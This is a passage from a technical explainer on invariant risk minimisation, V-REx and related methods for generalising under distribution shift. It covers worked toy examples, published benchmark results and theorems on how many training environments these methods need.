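The results of an independent test are more mixed. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, trained networks to predict how much energy a block of material stores when stretched. The input is a map of the block's stiffness, with a stiff handwritten digit embedded in soft material. The digit is up to 100 and 90 times as stiff as its surroundings in the two training environments, and up to 75 and 50 times in the two test environments. The physics is the same in all four, so only the distribution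 of inputs changes (covariate shift). The table gives the root-mean-square errors for the best method with each network and for ERM.

| Network and method | Test, stiffness 75 | Test, stiffness 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, ERM | 55.5 | 92.5 |
| Simple network, IRM | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| Convolutional network, ERM | 22.5 | 35.8 |
| Convolutional network, V-REx | 8.8 | 7.9 |

Yuan and colleagues chose the settings without looking at the test environments, so these gains are more convincing than those on Colored MNIST. However, IRM also beat ERM, and it beat V-REx on the simple network. A third method did best with both networks on a second dataset, built from letters. The argument that IRM cannot help under covariate shift assumes that the model learns the true relation exactly, and a network trained on 4,000 examples may not do that. V-REx has a practical advantage for large networks because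 its penalty uses only the risks and needs no extra gradient calculation.

### When one environment is noisier

Equal risk is the wrong target if the label is harder to predict in some environments than in others. Suppose that in the two-bit model shape is wrong 10% of the time in the first environment and 25% in the second, while colour is still wrong 10% and 20% of the time. The best shape-only rule has c = 0.65 and risks of 0.191 and 0.386. Its variance is 0.0095, about twice that of the colour rule at c = 0.7, and its average risk is also higher, at 0.289 against 0.255. The colour rule therefore has a lower V-REx objective than the shape rule for every λ.

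The strictest version of V-REx requires exactly equal risks in the two environments. The best weighted sum of the two bits that meets this requirement is about −0.10 × shape + 0.12 × colour. The negative weight makes shape count as evidence against the label, which cancels part of the advantage that colour has in the first environment. The risk is 0.48 in both environments, barely better than always guessing zero.

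IRM does not solve this example either. Changing how often a bit is wrong also changes the average label given that bit, which here is 0.8 × shape in one environment and 0.5 × shape in the other. An example that separates the two methods needs noise that changes while this average stays fixed, as in the three-variable model with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The stable rule Ŷ = X₁ has risks of 10 and 20. The only linear rule with equal risks is Ŷ = X₂, with a risk of 1 in both environments. With a large λ, V-REx therefore uses the spurious variable X₂, while IRM uses the cause X₁. If the variance of the noise in X₂ then rises to 100, the V-REx rule has a risk of 100, compared with 88 for ERM.

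*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* works through the other cases for this model. If only the noise in X₂ changes, V-REx finds the stable rule. If the noise in Y and the noise in X₂ both vary freely, no linear rule has equal risks everywhere. The paper also defends the V-REx answer when only Y becomes noisier. The risk of predicting from the cause then rises without limit as the noise in Y grows, whereas predicting from X₂ has the same risk in every environment. So someone who wants steady performance may prefer the rule that V-REx finds, but they would need good reason to think that X₂ will stay reliable, and the training data alone cannot provide it.

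The problem also appears in the artificial regression tasks from the original IRM paper. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx did about as well as IRM on these tasks when only the noise in the spurious variables changed, with errors in the estimated weights below 0.01. When the noise in the label changed instead, V-REx's error on the spurious variables' weights reached 19.15 in one task, compared with 0.10 for IRM.

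Subtracting a baseline from each risk, as in robust optimisation, did not repair this. Using the variance of Y as the baseline cut the 19.15 to 1.04, but raised the error from about 0.001 to 0.8 or more on some of the tasks V-REx had previously solved. The reason may be the same as in the three-variable model, where the variance of Y is 2σ², which equals the risk of always guessing zero. After the subtraction, this useless predictor has equal risks across environments, while the stable rule still does not.

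Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose a better baseline, the lowest risk that any available predictor achieves in that environment. Subtracting this baseline from a predictor's risk gives its *regret*. In their example, one distribution always produces 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to guess the mean, and the only guesses allowed are 0.3 and 0.6. Under squared loss, the guess of 0.3 has risks of 0.04 and 0.29, and the guess of 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. Robust optimisation selects 0.6, and so would V-REx with a large λ, although 0.3 is closer overall to the true means of 0.1 and 0.5. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3, because its worst regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) presents a later method that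 also adapts to unknown noise levels.

Using regret instead of risk would not solve the problem in the three-variable model, though. The best predictor in each environment uses X₂ and has a risk just under 1, so the stable rule's regret is about 9 in one environment and 19 in the other. IRM avoids this problem because it compares a predictor only with others built on the same features. No predictor that uses only X₁ has a lower risk than Ŷ = X₁ in either environment, however noisy Y is.

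Covariate shift and unequal noise often occur together, for instance in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compares the methods under these conditions on simulated robot-control tasks with spurious inputs. V-REx beat both IRM and ERM on two tasks, over ten runs each, with settings chosen on a third task. Here the benefit under covariate shift seems to have outweighed the harm from unequal noise, but the experimenters had again added the spurious inputs themselves.

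### The theorem behind equal risks

V-REx has a theoretical guarantee that makes the role of noise explicit. Theorem 2 of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* applies to predictors that output a probability distribution for Y, with a loss that only the true distribution minimises, such as cross-entropy. It assumes an environment for every possible intervention on the inputs. Among the predictors with equal risk in all these environments, the one with the lowest risk outputs the true distribution of Y given its causes, for every input x.

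The theorem assumes that the inputs include all the causes of Y, that no intervention changes how Y depends on them, and that the smallest achievable loss is the same at every x. Under these assumptions, the true causal rule has the same expected loss at every x, so its risk stays the same when an intervention changes which inputs occur. Any other rule differs from it at some x, and has higher risk than the causal rule in the environment where an intervention always sets the input to that x.

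The theorem needs infinitely many environments, and its proposers offer it only as an insight into the principle. A companion result for linear models requires three interventions on each input variable. The equal-noise assumption is also strict, because it applies to individual inputs as well as to whole environments. If some X-rays are inherently harder to read than others, a hospital that sees more of them will have a higher risk even under the correct rule, and V-REx will penalise that rule. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* later proved a linear version under weaker conditions, but that version still requires the causal rule to have the same risk in every environment.

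## Why do both methods learn nothing extra from one environment or a random split?

IRM and V-REx learn from differences between environments. With only one environment there are no differences to use, so both methods give the ERM solution.

### One environment

Let f be the ERM solution, the available predictor with the lowest risk. It can be written as w ∘ Φ, a classifier w on top of a representation Φ. No other classifier v on Φ can have a lower risk than w, because v ∘ Φ would then have a lower risk than f. So f satisfies the IRM constraint, and since no other predictor has a lower risk, f also solves the IRM problem.

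The same reasoning covers IRMv1. A network can usually rescale its own output, so it can also produce any multiple of f. Since f already minimises the risk, no multiplier gives a lower risk than 1.0. The slope of the risk at 1.0 is therefore zero, and f minimises both the risk and the penalty for every λ. With one environment, the V-REx penalty is the variance of a single number, which is zero for every predictor, so the V-REx objective is the ERM objective.

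In practice, IRMv1 can do worse than ERM here, because a large λ can still hold the predictor close to zero. The penalty then hinders training without helping to identify the stable feature.

Invariant causal prediction gives a more cautious answer when there is only one environment. Peters and colleagues point out that the empty set of variables then always passes the test, so no variable belongs to every passing set and the method identifies no causes. IRM and V-REx, however, have to return a predictor. In the three-variable model with only the σ² = 10 environment, they return the full regression, which puts a weight of 0.91 on the spurious variable X₂. The penalty is zero, which looks like perfect invariance even though no environments have been compared.

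### A random split

Suppose we merge the two training environments of the two-bit model in equal parts, shuffle the examples and split them in half. Colour was wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other, so in the pool and, apart from sampling noise, in each half, it is wrong 15% of the time. Shape is still wrong 25% of the time.

For the rule f = c × colour, the average of fY is 0.85c − 0.15c = 0.7c in both halves. At c = 0.7, the slope c² − 0.7c is zero in both, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The risk is ½(1 − 0.7²) = 0.255 in both, so the variance is zero too. The shape rule also has zero penalty and zero variance, but its risk is 0.375, so colour has a lower objective than shape under both methods at every λ.

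The table compares the true environments with the random halves. Both use the same examples and differ only in how the examples are grouped.

| Predictor | Average risk | IRMv1 penalty: true / random | Risk variance: true / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only, c = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Colour only, c = 0.7 | 0.255 | 0.0098 / 0 | 0.0049 / 0 |
| ERM, both bits | 0.218 | 0.0036 / 0 | 0.0026 / 0 |

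Both methods return the last rule, because it has the lowest risk and its penalty is now zero. This holds for any data and any number of random parts. If the parts have the same distribution, every predictor has the same risk in all of them, so the proof for one environment applies.

### The pool does not contain the answer

A cleverer penalty would not help, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show by describing two processes that produce the same pool:

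- *Shape is stable.* Shape is wrong 25% of the time in both environments, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one and 10% in the other.
- *Colour is stable.* Colour is wrong 15% of the time in both environments, and shape is wrong 20% of the time in one and 30% in the other.

In the merged data, each combination of label, shape and colour is as common under one process as under the other. An algorithm that receives only the merged data therefore learns the same predictor under both processes, and whichever bits that predictor uses, it will fail to generalise under at least one of them. Random group labels add no information because they do not depend on which process produced the data. Methods that infer a split from the merged data need a further assumption.

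IRM can distinguish the two cases when it is given the true environments. Lin and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, where shape is stable, and found a test accuracy of 14.5% for ERM and 66.4% for IRM. They then built a version in which colour is stable and shape predicts the correct label only 10% of the time in the test environment. On that version, ERM reached 80.1% and IRM 84.7%. ERM did well because the stable feature happened to be the stronger one.

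### Sampling noise

Random halves of a real dataset differ slightly, so the penalties are not exactly zero. When the 50,000 training images in Colored MNIST are split randomly in half, the colour rule's error rate typically differs between the halves by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 10 points between the true environments. The penalties grow with the square of this gap, so for the colour rule they are on average about a thousandth of their size with the true environments.

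These small differences carry no information about stability. Shape is wrong more often than colour, so its error rate fluctuates more, typically by about 0.4 points. In roughly 56% of random splits, shape will look less stable than colour, whichever of Lin and colleagues' two processes produced the data. A λ large enough to act on such differences would give a predictor that depends on the shuffle.

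Noise can also cause problems when the environments are real. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments in which colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and changed all the error rates slightly to imitate finite samples. Shape's error rate, which had been 25% in every environment, became 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. The shape rule was still very nearly invariant, but when they required the IRMv1 slopes to be exactly zero, the only remaining solution was to guess zero every time. So λ must be large enough to act on real differences between environments but small enough to tolerate noise. No value of λ meets both conditions for random halves, because they have no real differences.

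### What makes a set of environments useful

The environments have to meet two conditions:

- The relation between each spurious feature and the label must differ between environments.
- The relation between the invariant features and the label must be the same in all of them.

Lin and colleagues state both conditions in terms of prediction. Learning which environment an example came from should improve a prediction based only on a spurious feature, but not one based on the invariant features. In the two-bit model, knowing the environment lets a colour-only predictor use a weight of 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, which lowers its average risk from 0.255 to 0.250, but it doesn't help a shape-only predictor. If the environments are random halves of the data, it helps neither predictor. Lin and colleagues work with a method that searches for a split using extra information such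 as time or place. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient for the method to find the invariant features.

Arjovsky and colleagues warn in their original paper that two random subsets of a large dataset are not diverse, because they follow the same distribution. They add that splitting on an arbitrary variable can produce diversity, but may also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance.

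The second danger is easy to run into with medical records. Suppose half the patients in a dataset have pneumonia, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy. Later, 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy receive antibiotics, regardless of what their X-rays show. Someone then splits the patients by whether they received antibiotics. Among patients with a shadow, 92% of the treated have pneumonia, compared with 43% of the untreated. The shadow is still as good a clue as before, but IRM would reject it because the split has made its relation to the label vary between the two groups.

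Peters and colleagues give a rule that excludes this split. It allows the data to be divided only by a variable that the label does not affect, directly or indirectly, such as one whose value was set before the label's. The invariant relation, which is the distribution of the label given its direct causes, is then the same in every part. But the rule does not ensure that the spurious relations vary, and they leave open how many of the causes such a split can reveal.

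The most extreme violation is to split by the label itself. The best prediction is then always +1 in one group and always −1 in the other, so no feature supports a single classifier that is optimal in both, and IRM has no solution. The practical penalties don't detect this. In the two-bit model the two groups are mirror images, so the ERM predictor has zero slope and the same risk in both, and IRMv1 and V-REx again return the ERM solution.

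### Different cameras, same backgrounds

Environments can look different and still add nothing to what either method learns. Suppose two sets of cow pictures come from two cameras pointed at the same fields. The sets differ visibly in sharpness and tone, but grass is equally strong evidence of a cow in both. If both cameras record the grass equally well, a predictor that relies on it has zero penalty under either method.

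With a worse second camera, IRM and V-REx can even do worse than ERM. Blur hides an animal's outline before it hides a field's colour. In the two-bit model, the second camera might raise shape's error rate from 25% to 30% and leave colour's at 15%. The best weight for a shape-only rule is then 0.5 with the first camera and 0.4 with the second, while the best weight for a colour-only rule is 0.7 with both. IRM, and V-REx with a very large λ, would drop shape and rely on colour alone. If the test has the same mix of cameras but colour is wrong 90% of the time, the colour-only rule has a risk of 1.305, compared with about 1.05 for ERM, which still gives shape some weight. These environments break both conditions, because shape, the useful feature, varies in reliability between them, while colour, the spurious one, does not.

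### Two environments from one source

Environment labels can be misleading. Two folders of X-rays may have different names because two people uploaded them, although both come from the same hospital and the same months. Splitting the data by folder is then effectively a random split, so both penalties are zero except for noise.

Partial mixing is probably more common. Suppose each folder takes 60% of its images from one source and 40% from the other. In the two-bit model, colour is then wrong 14% of the time in one folder and 16% in the other. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, so the colour rule's penalties fall to a twenty-fifth of their original size. The λ at which the shape rule has a lower IRMv1 loss than the colour rule rises from about 25 to about 610, which also leaves less room before the method starts reacting to noise.

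Mixing sources still preserves the invariant relation, because a relation that is the same in every source is the same in any mixture of them. Peters and colleagues use this to show that their guarantee against naming false causes still holds when someone groups the data wrongly, although the method may then find fewer of the true causes.

### A spurious feature that never varies

The hardest case is a spurious feature whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment and changes only after training. Under IRM's definition, such a feature is invariant across the training data. Lin and colleagues prove for their own method that adding it to the true invariant features incurs no penalty and improves the predictions, so the objective always favours including it. A larger λ or more examples from the same environments would not change this.

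V-REx has the same limitation, because it extrapolates only in directions in which the training environments differ. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assumes that these differences are representative of the changes at test time.

Removing one spurious feature can also leave the predictor dependent on another. For example, the two-bit model could have a third bit, a mark that the scanner prints on the border of each image, which is wrong 15% of the time in both environments. Colour is still wrong 10% and 20% of the time. IRM, and V-REx with a very large λ, correctly drop colour and then combine shape with the mark. This is the old ERM rule with the mark in place of colour, so the prediction follows the mark whenever the mark and shape disagree. If the mark is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment, the risk is 0.985, nearly twice that of always guessing zero.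 Nothing in the training data indicates that the mark should be dropped. Finding that out requires knowing how the scanner prints it, or having another environment in which its relation to the label is different.

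## How many environments are needed, and how different must they be?

With several spurious features, IRM and V-REx can fail even if each feature's relation to the label changes between environments. If colour becomes less reliable from one environment to the next while a scanner mark becomes more reliable, some combination of the two may be equally reliable in both environments, and IRM and V-REx will then treat that combination as stable. Each further environment makes such a combination harder to find, and for linear models there are theorems about how many environments are enough.

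### Two spurious features and two environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study the problem in a model with a label Y of −1 or +1 and two groups of features:

- stable features = Y·μ_c + normal noise with variance σ_c², the same in every environment
- spurious features = Y·μ_e + normal noise with variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment e

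The predictor receives a linear mixture of all these features. It could recover each one from the mixture, but the features are not labelled as stable or unstable. The model also assumes unlimited data from every environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling noise.

Suppose there is one stable feature with mean Y and two spurious features, all with variance 1, and both labels are equally common. The spurious features have means 2Y and 0 in the first training environment, and 0 and 2Y in the second. Each one therefore predicts the label in only one environment, but their sum has mean 2Y and variance 2 in both. For a normal feature with mean mY and variance v, the log-odds of a positive label are 2m/v times the feature. The best classifier on the sum is therefore log-odds = 2 × sum in both environments, so the direction (1, 1) passes IRM's test exactly.

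Now suppose the spurious means at test time are (−2, −2). The accuracies follow from the normal distribution.

| Features used | Accuracy, both training environments | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the spurious features only | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Stable feature and the sum | 95.8% | 4.2% |

Among linear rules, ERM also selects the rule in the last row, because by symmetry it gives the two spurious features equal weight. This rule has zero IRM penalty and the same risk in both environments, so IRM, IRMv1 and V-REx all return the ERM solution for any λ.

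A third training environment with spurious means (2, 2) rules out the blend. The sum has mean 4Y in that environment, so the best classifier on it is "log-odds = 4 × sum". With equal variances, a blend passes the invariance test only if its mean is the same in all three environments. Because the points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) do not lie on one line, the only such blend gives both features zero weight.

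The third environment must lie off the line through the first two. An environment with means (1, 1) would differ from both but add nothing, because the sum would still have mean 2Y. The same is true of (5, −3), even though it is much further away.

### The linear threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general version. Let d_s be the number of spurious features. If more than d_s environments meet some technical conditions, every linear representation that passes IRM's test with a non-zero classifier uses none of the spurious features. With d_s environments or fewer, and linearly independent means, some representation passes the test, uses spurious features and has a lower training risk than the best stable rule. IRM minimises training risk among the representations that pass, so it will select one that uses spurious features.

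The resulting predictor is not guaranteed to rely mostly on the stable features. With too few environments, a predictor built only from a blend of spurious features can also pass. It makes fewer errors than the best stable rule in any environment where the blend has the higher ratio of mean to standard deviation, provided the labels are not too unbalanced. In the example above, the ratios are 1.41 for the sum and 1 for the stable feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that strong blends are more likely when there are far fewer environments than spurious features, as they expect with complex data such as images.

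One simulation had three stable features and six spurious ones. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the stable features alone, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label held. The test data reversed the means of the spurious features. With six or fewer training environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM, although an occasional run with exactly six found the stable rule. With more than six, IRM did far better and came close to the best stable rule. Even in this simple setting, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned.

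The exact threshold seems to be off by one when the noise levels differ between environments. For example, suppose a single spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second, while the stable feature has mean 0.75 and variance 1 in both. The blend 2 × stable + spurious then has mean 2.5 and variance 5 in the first environment, and mean 3.5 and variance 7 in the second. The ratio of mean to variance is one half in both, so the blend passes IRM's test even though there are two environments and only one spurious feature. Its accuracy is 87% in the first environment and 91% in the second, compared with 77% for the stable feature.

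The theorem formally excludes this case with a condition on the variances, which Rosenfeld and colleagues describe as mild. With exactly d_s + 1 environments in general position, however, the condition never holds, because the ratios it requires to differ are always equal. A third environment with mean 1 and variance 3 would remove the blend. The safer reading is that d_s + 1 environments are enough if the variances are equal and d_s + 2 if they are not. Either way, the number rises by one with each additional spurious feature.

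### General position

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for linear IRM in the original paper. It covers regression, does not assume normal distributions, and allows the inputs to be a scrambled mixture of stable and spurious variables. For d inputs and a representation of rank r, meaning one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs, it asks for more than

d − r + d/r

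training environments in "linear general position". A predictor that is invariant across those environments is then invariant across all possible ones. For d = 10 the bound is 19 at r = 1, 13 at r = 2 and 7 at r = 5. (The definition of general position requires strictly more than this number, so 20 environments at r = 1, though the theorem itself says "at least".)

Environments are in general position when the corrections they imply for a wrong rule differ in enough independent ways. For any linear rule, each environment has a gradient, a list of d numbers that gives the change in weights that would reduce the risk there fastest. If the rule is optimal on top of a representation in some environment, its gradient there must lie in the directions that the representation discards, and a representation of rank r discards d − r of them. The environments are in general position if, for every rule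 except the stable one, their gradients span more than d − r directions. No representation of rank r can then make a wrong rule optimal in every environment.

This also explains the formula, because m gradients fit into d − r directions only if r(m − d + r) independent conditions hold. A misleading rule has d adjustable weights, which are enough to satisfy d conditions. Once r(m − d + r) is larger than d, such a rule exists only by accident, and rearranging that inequality gives m > d − r + d/r. A representation with a higher rank needs fewer environments because it discards fewer directions in which disagreement between environments could go undetected.

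Rosenfeld and colleagues raise several objections to this guarantee. The IRM objective does not fix the rank of the solution, so the theorem does not determine which bound applies to the predictor that training finds. The bound also depends on the number of observed inputs, which can be far larger than the number of underlying features, and the theorem does not cover cases with fewer environments than the bound requires. In their simulated setting, with nine features and an ideal representation of rank three, the formula gives 9, so the guarantee would start at ten environments, but IRM began to work at about seven.

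The formula cannot simply be ignored, but it can overstate how many environments are needed, as the three-variable model shows. With d = 2 and r = 1 the bound is 3, so the guarantee requires four environments. But the two environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 were enough to leave Ŷ = X₁ as the only useful linear rule.

Some other pairs of environments are not enough. Suppose X₁ has variance 1 in both environments, while the noise in Y and the noise in X₂ both have variance 1 in the first environment and variances 2 and 3, respectively, in the second. The rule 0.77X₁ + 0.33X₂ passes IRM's test in both. Its mean squared errors are 0.57 and 1.23, compared with 1 and 2 for the stable rule, so IRM chooses it. These noise levels are not specially matched, and many other pairs would leave a similar loophole. Adding a third environment in which the two noise variances are 1 and 3 would close the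 loophole in this example.

### What V-REx needs

V-REx has a comparable guarantee for linear models. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* shows that a model with the same risk in every environment must have the causal weights if the environments include three different interventions on each input variable. An intervention holds that variable at a chosen value.

To see why, suppose someone fixes X₂ at the value x in the three-variable model. This does not affect Y, so the mean squared error of a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ is a₂²x² plus a term that does not depend on x. If the risks at x = 1 and x = 2 are equal, a₂ must be zero. If the risks are also equal when X₁ is fixed at 1 and at 2, then a₁ must be 1.

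Two interventions happen to be enough in this case, but x = 5 and x = −5 would not be, since their squares are equal. In general, the risk is a quadratic function of x, and a non-constant quadratic can take the same value at two points but not at three.

With ten input variables, this guarantee would require thirty environments, each from an experiment that sets one variable without changing the noise in the label. That is more practical in a laboratory that can knock out genes one at a time than with a collection of photographs.

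### Why two environments are enough on Colored MNIST

The networks in the Colored MNIST experiments receive 392 numbers per image, from two colour channels of 14 by 14 pixels. With d = 392 and r = 1, the formula d − r + d/r gives 783, while the experiments used two environments. The theorem does not cover neural networks, and Arjovsky and colleagues call it pessimistic and report that two environments often suffice.

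Kamath and colleagues prove for the two-bit model that any two different colour error rates leave exactly the same set of invariant predictors as all possible error rates together. This holds for both the original IRM condition and the weaker test with a single multiplier. More environments of the same kind would rule out nothing further, because only one spurious attribute, colour, varies, and a single number, its error rate, describes its relation to the label.

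This changes if the images also carry a second spurious attribute, such as a mark on the border. Suppose colour is wrong 10% of the time in the first environment and 20% in the second, while the mark is wrong 20% and then 10% of the time. A predictor can count how many of these two clues point to +1. In both environments, both clues are right in 72% of cases, both are wrong in 2%, and they disagree in 26%. The count is therefore perfectly invariant across the two environments, and its risk is 0.169, against 0.375 for shape. If each clue is wrong 90% of the time at test, the risk of using the count rises to 1.62. A third environment in which each clue is wrong 40% of the time would show that the count is not invariant, because both clues would be right in only 36% of cases and both wrong in 16%.

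A rule that combines colour and mark can satisfy IRMv1 even without the mirrored error rates in that example. If the mark is wrong 25% of the time in one environment and 15% in the other, the exact match disappears, but the rule 0.44 × colour + 0.48 × mark still has a slope of zero in both environments, with a risk of about 0.20. IRMv1 imposes one equation per environment, and two equations can often be satisfied by adjusting two weights.

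### When a few environments speak for many

Kamath and colleagues also ask, more generally, when the invariances in a few training environments hold across a whole family of environments. They describe a family by a parameter, such as the colour error rate, and a function that maps each parameter value to a distribution over inputs and labels.

They prove that if this function is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments, covering a whole range of parameter values, can be misleading. For example, a scanner's mark might be wrong 15% of the time in every year up to 2020 and become steadily less reliable afterwards. Data from any number of the earlier years would make the mark look invariant.

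The situation is much better if the function is *analytic*, which roughly means that its behaviour on any small range determines its behaviour everywhere, as with a polynomial. The scanner could not then change course in 2020. If there are also only finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two distinct environments determine the invariances of the whole family under the original IRM condition. For the single-multiplier test, the general proof needs a whole range of parameter values, although two are enough in the two-bit model.

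This result differs from the linear threshold, where hundreds of spurious features call for hundreds of environments, because the two-bit model has fewer possible representations. Its four possible inputs can form only 15 different groupings, so a misleading one would match across two environments only by coincidence, as the count of colour and mark did. Continuous features can be blended in infinitely many ways, so a learner can adjust the blend until it matches. Images seem closer to the continuous case, because a neural network can adjust its features in very many ways. Kamath and colleagues' extension to infinitely many inputs again requires a whole range of environments.

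The analytic assumption also seems hard to check in practice. The training data cannot show whether next year's scanner will follow the same formula as this year's.

### How large the differences must be

All these theorems assume unlimited data and exact solutions, so two environments that differ only slightly still count as two separate environments. In practice, the size of the difference matters as much as the number of environments.

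We can calculate how much using the two-bit model. The table keeps the average colour error rate at 15% and varies the gap between the two training environments. The second column gives the λ above which the shape rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than colour alone (at c = 0.7), and the third gives the λ above which it has a lower objective than the ERM rule. The last column gives the number of examples per environment at which the colour rule's true penalty is 100 times the penalty the shape rule gets from sampling noise alone.

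| Gap in colour error rate | λ to beat colour alone | λ to beat the ERM rule | Examples per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 3 | 10 | 400 |
| 20 points | 6 | 22 | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 25 | 87 | 3,800 |
| 5 points | 98 | 350 | 15,000 |
| 2 points | 610 | 2,200 | 96,000 |

Halving the gap makes every number in the table about four times as large, because the penalty depends on the square of the gap. The variance in V-REx also shrinks with the square of the gap, and the λ at which shape beats colour alone is the same for both methods. With a gap of 2 points, a team would need a very strong penalty and a lot of data. When the gap is this small, adding one environment that differs sharply from the others would probably help more than adding several similar ones.

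The gap between the training environments also determines how far the methods have to extrapolate. If colour is wrong 14% and 16% of the time in the training environments, the weights on their risks that give the test risk are −37 and 38 instead of −7 and 8, so any error in the estimated risks has nearly five times the effect.

A large difference between environments in how colour relates to the label helps only if shape's relation to the label varies less, as Choe and colleagues showed in experiments where shape was also unstable. Environments that differ greatly in every respect are therefore not ideal, and choosing better ones requires some idea of which relation is stable.

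### Getting by with fewer environments

The linear threshold applies to IRM and similar objectives, but a method that uses more information about each environment may need fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for which the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features.

They keep the model with normally distributed features but change the noise. In each environment, the spurious features have their own randomly generated pattern of variances and correlations, while the stable features have the same distribution, given the label, everywhere. The method works in rounds:

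1. Divide the training environments into small groups, one for each round.
2. Using only the first group, find the largest set of feature combinations whose variances and correlations, given the label, are the same in every environment of the group. Discard everything else.
3. Repeat with the next group, starting from the combinations that survived.
4. Stop when the number of combinations equals the number of stable features, and train an ordinary classifier on them.

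A spurious combination of features may match across one group of environments by chance, but the random noise patterns in the next group are independent of those in the first, so the combination is unlikely to match again. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions and none of the stable ones. For 1,000 spurious features, this means about ten rounds, each with a modest number of environments, although the theorem does not specify the constants. The linear threshold would require more than 1,000 environments.

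Chen and colleagues show that the random noise patterns do not prevent IRM from failing. If there are no more environments than spurious features, and the means are linearly independent, some combination of purely spurious features still satisfies IRM's constraints. The proof represents these constraints as ellipsoids that all pass through the origin. When there are as many ellipsoids as dimensions, they must also meet at a second point, which corresponds to the spurious combination. ERM can also do worse than chance under the same assumptions.

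This method requires more assumptions. It needs unlimited data, a linear model and advance knowledge of how many stable features there are. The stable features must also keep the same distribution given the label, which rules out cases such as the three-variable model. The noise patterns must be random as well. In the earlier example with means (2, 0) and (0, 2) and equal variances, the sum of the spurious features would pass this test just as it passed IRM's. Chen and colleagues note that a simple algorithm could solve their model with a constant number of environments, but they set it aside as too brittle for other settings.

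Their experiment on artificial data used 3 stable and 32 spurious features, with 1,000 examples from each of 3 to 15 environments. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. CORAL, an older method that matches the means and correlations of features while it trains the classifier, also needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM. The theory predicts IRM's poor results, because even 15 environments is well below its threshold of 32.

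A second experiment added a row of 28 noise pixels to MNIST digits and split the 60,000 images into 12 groups. The full method does not work there, because its matching stage does not search for features that predict the label. Chen and colleagues instead tested versions of CORAL and found that matching features at several layers of the network worked better than matching them only at the last layer. In both experiments they chose the settings by test accuracy, so their results are open to the same doubt as IRM's result on Colored MNIST.

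## Why can both methods fail even with many environments, and what do later variants repair?

More environments help when a spurious feature looks stable only because the data covers too few conditions, but IRM and V-REx can also fail for other reasons. IRMv1 can accept a predictor that the original IRM constraint rejects. A flexible network can behave like the invariant rule near the training data and like ERM everywhere else. It can also memorise its training labels, which reduces both penalties to zero, and training can get stuck at a useless solution. Researchers have proposed repairs for each problem. Nearly all still need environment labels, and the one exception described below is a form of ERM.

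### What IRMv1 accepts and IRM rejects

Kamath and colleagues found a failure of IRMv1 by changing the error rates in the two-bit model. In their version, shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Shape is therefore both the stable feature and the more accurate one, so the problem looks easier than the original.

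| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Training risks | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version of IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

As λ grows, the IRMv1 solution moves steadily from the predictor in the ERM row towards the one in the last row, which relies more on colour. A stronger penalty therefore makes the predictor worse.

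The algebra shows why. Take a rule f = a × shape + b × colour. Let s be the share of cases where shape is right minus the share where it is wrong, which is 0.8 here, and let c be the same quantity for colour, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The slope that IRMv1 penalises is

a² + b² + 2absc − as − bc.

The terms that depend on the environment add up to bc(2as − 1). They vanish if b = 0, which is the shape rule, or if a = 1/(2s) = 0.625. In the second case, setting the rest of the slope to zero gives b² = ½ − 1/(4s²), so b is 0.33 or −0.33. Making colour more reliable has two effects, which cancel when a = 0.625. Colour agrees with the label more often, which favours a larger multiplier, but it also agrees with shape more often, which makes the predictions larger and so favours a smaller multiplier.

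The original IRM constraint rejects this rule. When shape and colour disagree, the label matches shape with probability 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other, so no single prediction is best in both. The rule predicts 0.29, which is too low in both environments. When shape and colour agree, it predicts 0.96, slightly above the correct values of 0.95 and 0.93. A larger multiplier would improve the first group of predictions and worsen the second, and at 1.0 these effects balance.

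Adding more environments does not fix this because the slope is a linear function of c. If it is zero at two values of c, it is zero at all of them, so a rule that passes in two such environments passes in every other one. Extra environments can only change which of the passing rules has the lowest average risk. The rule that uses colour has the lowest until colour's average error rate reaches about 29%.

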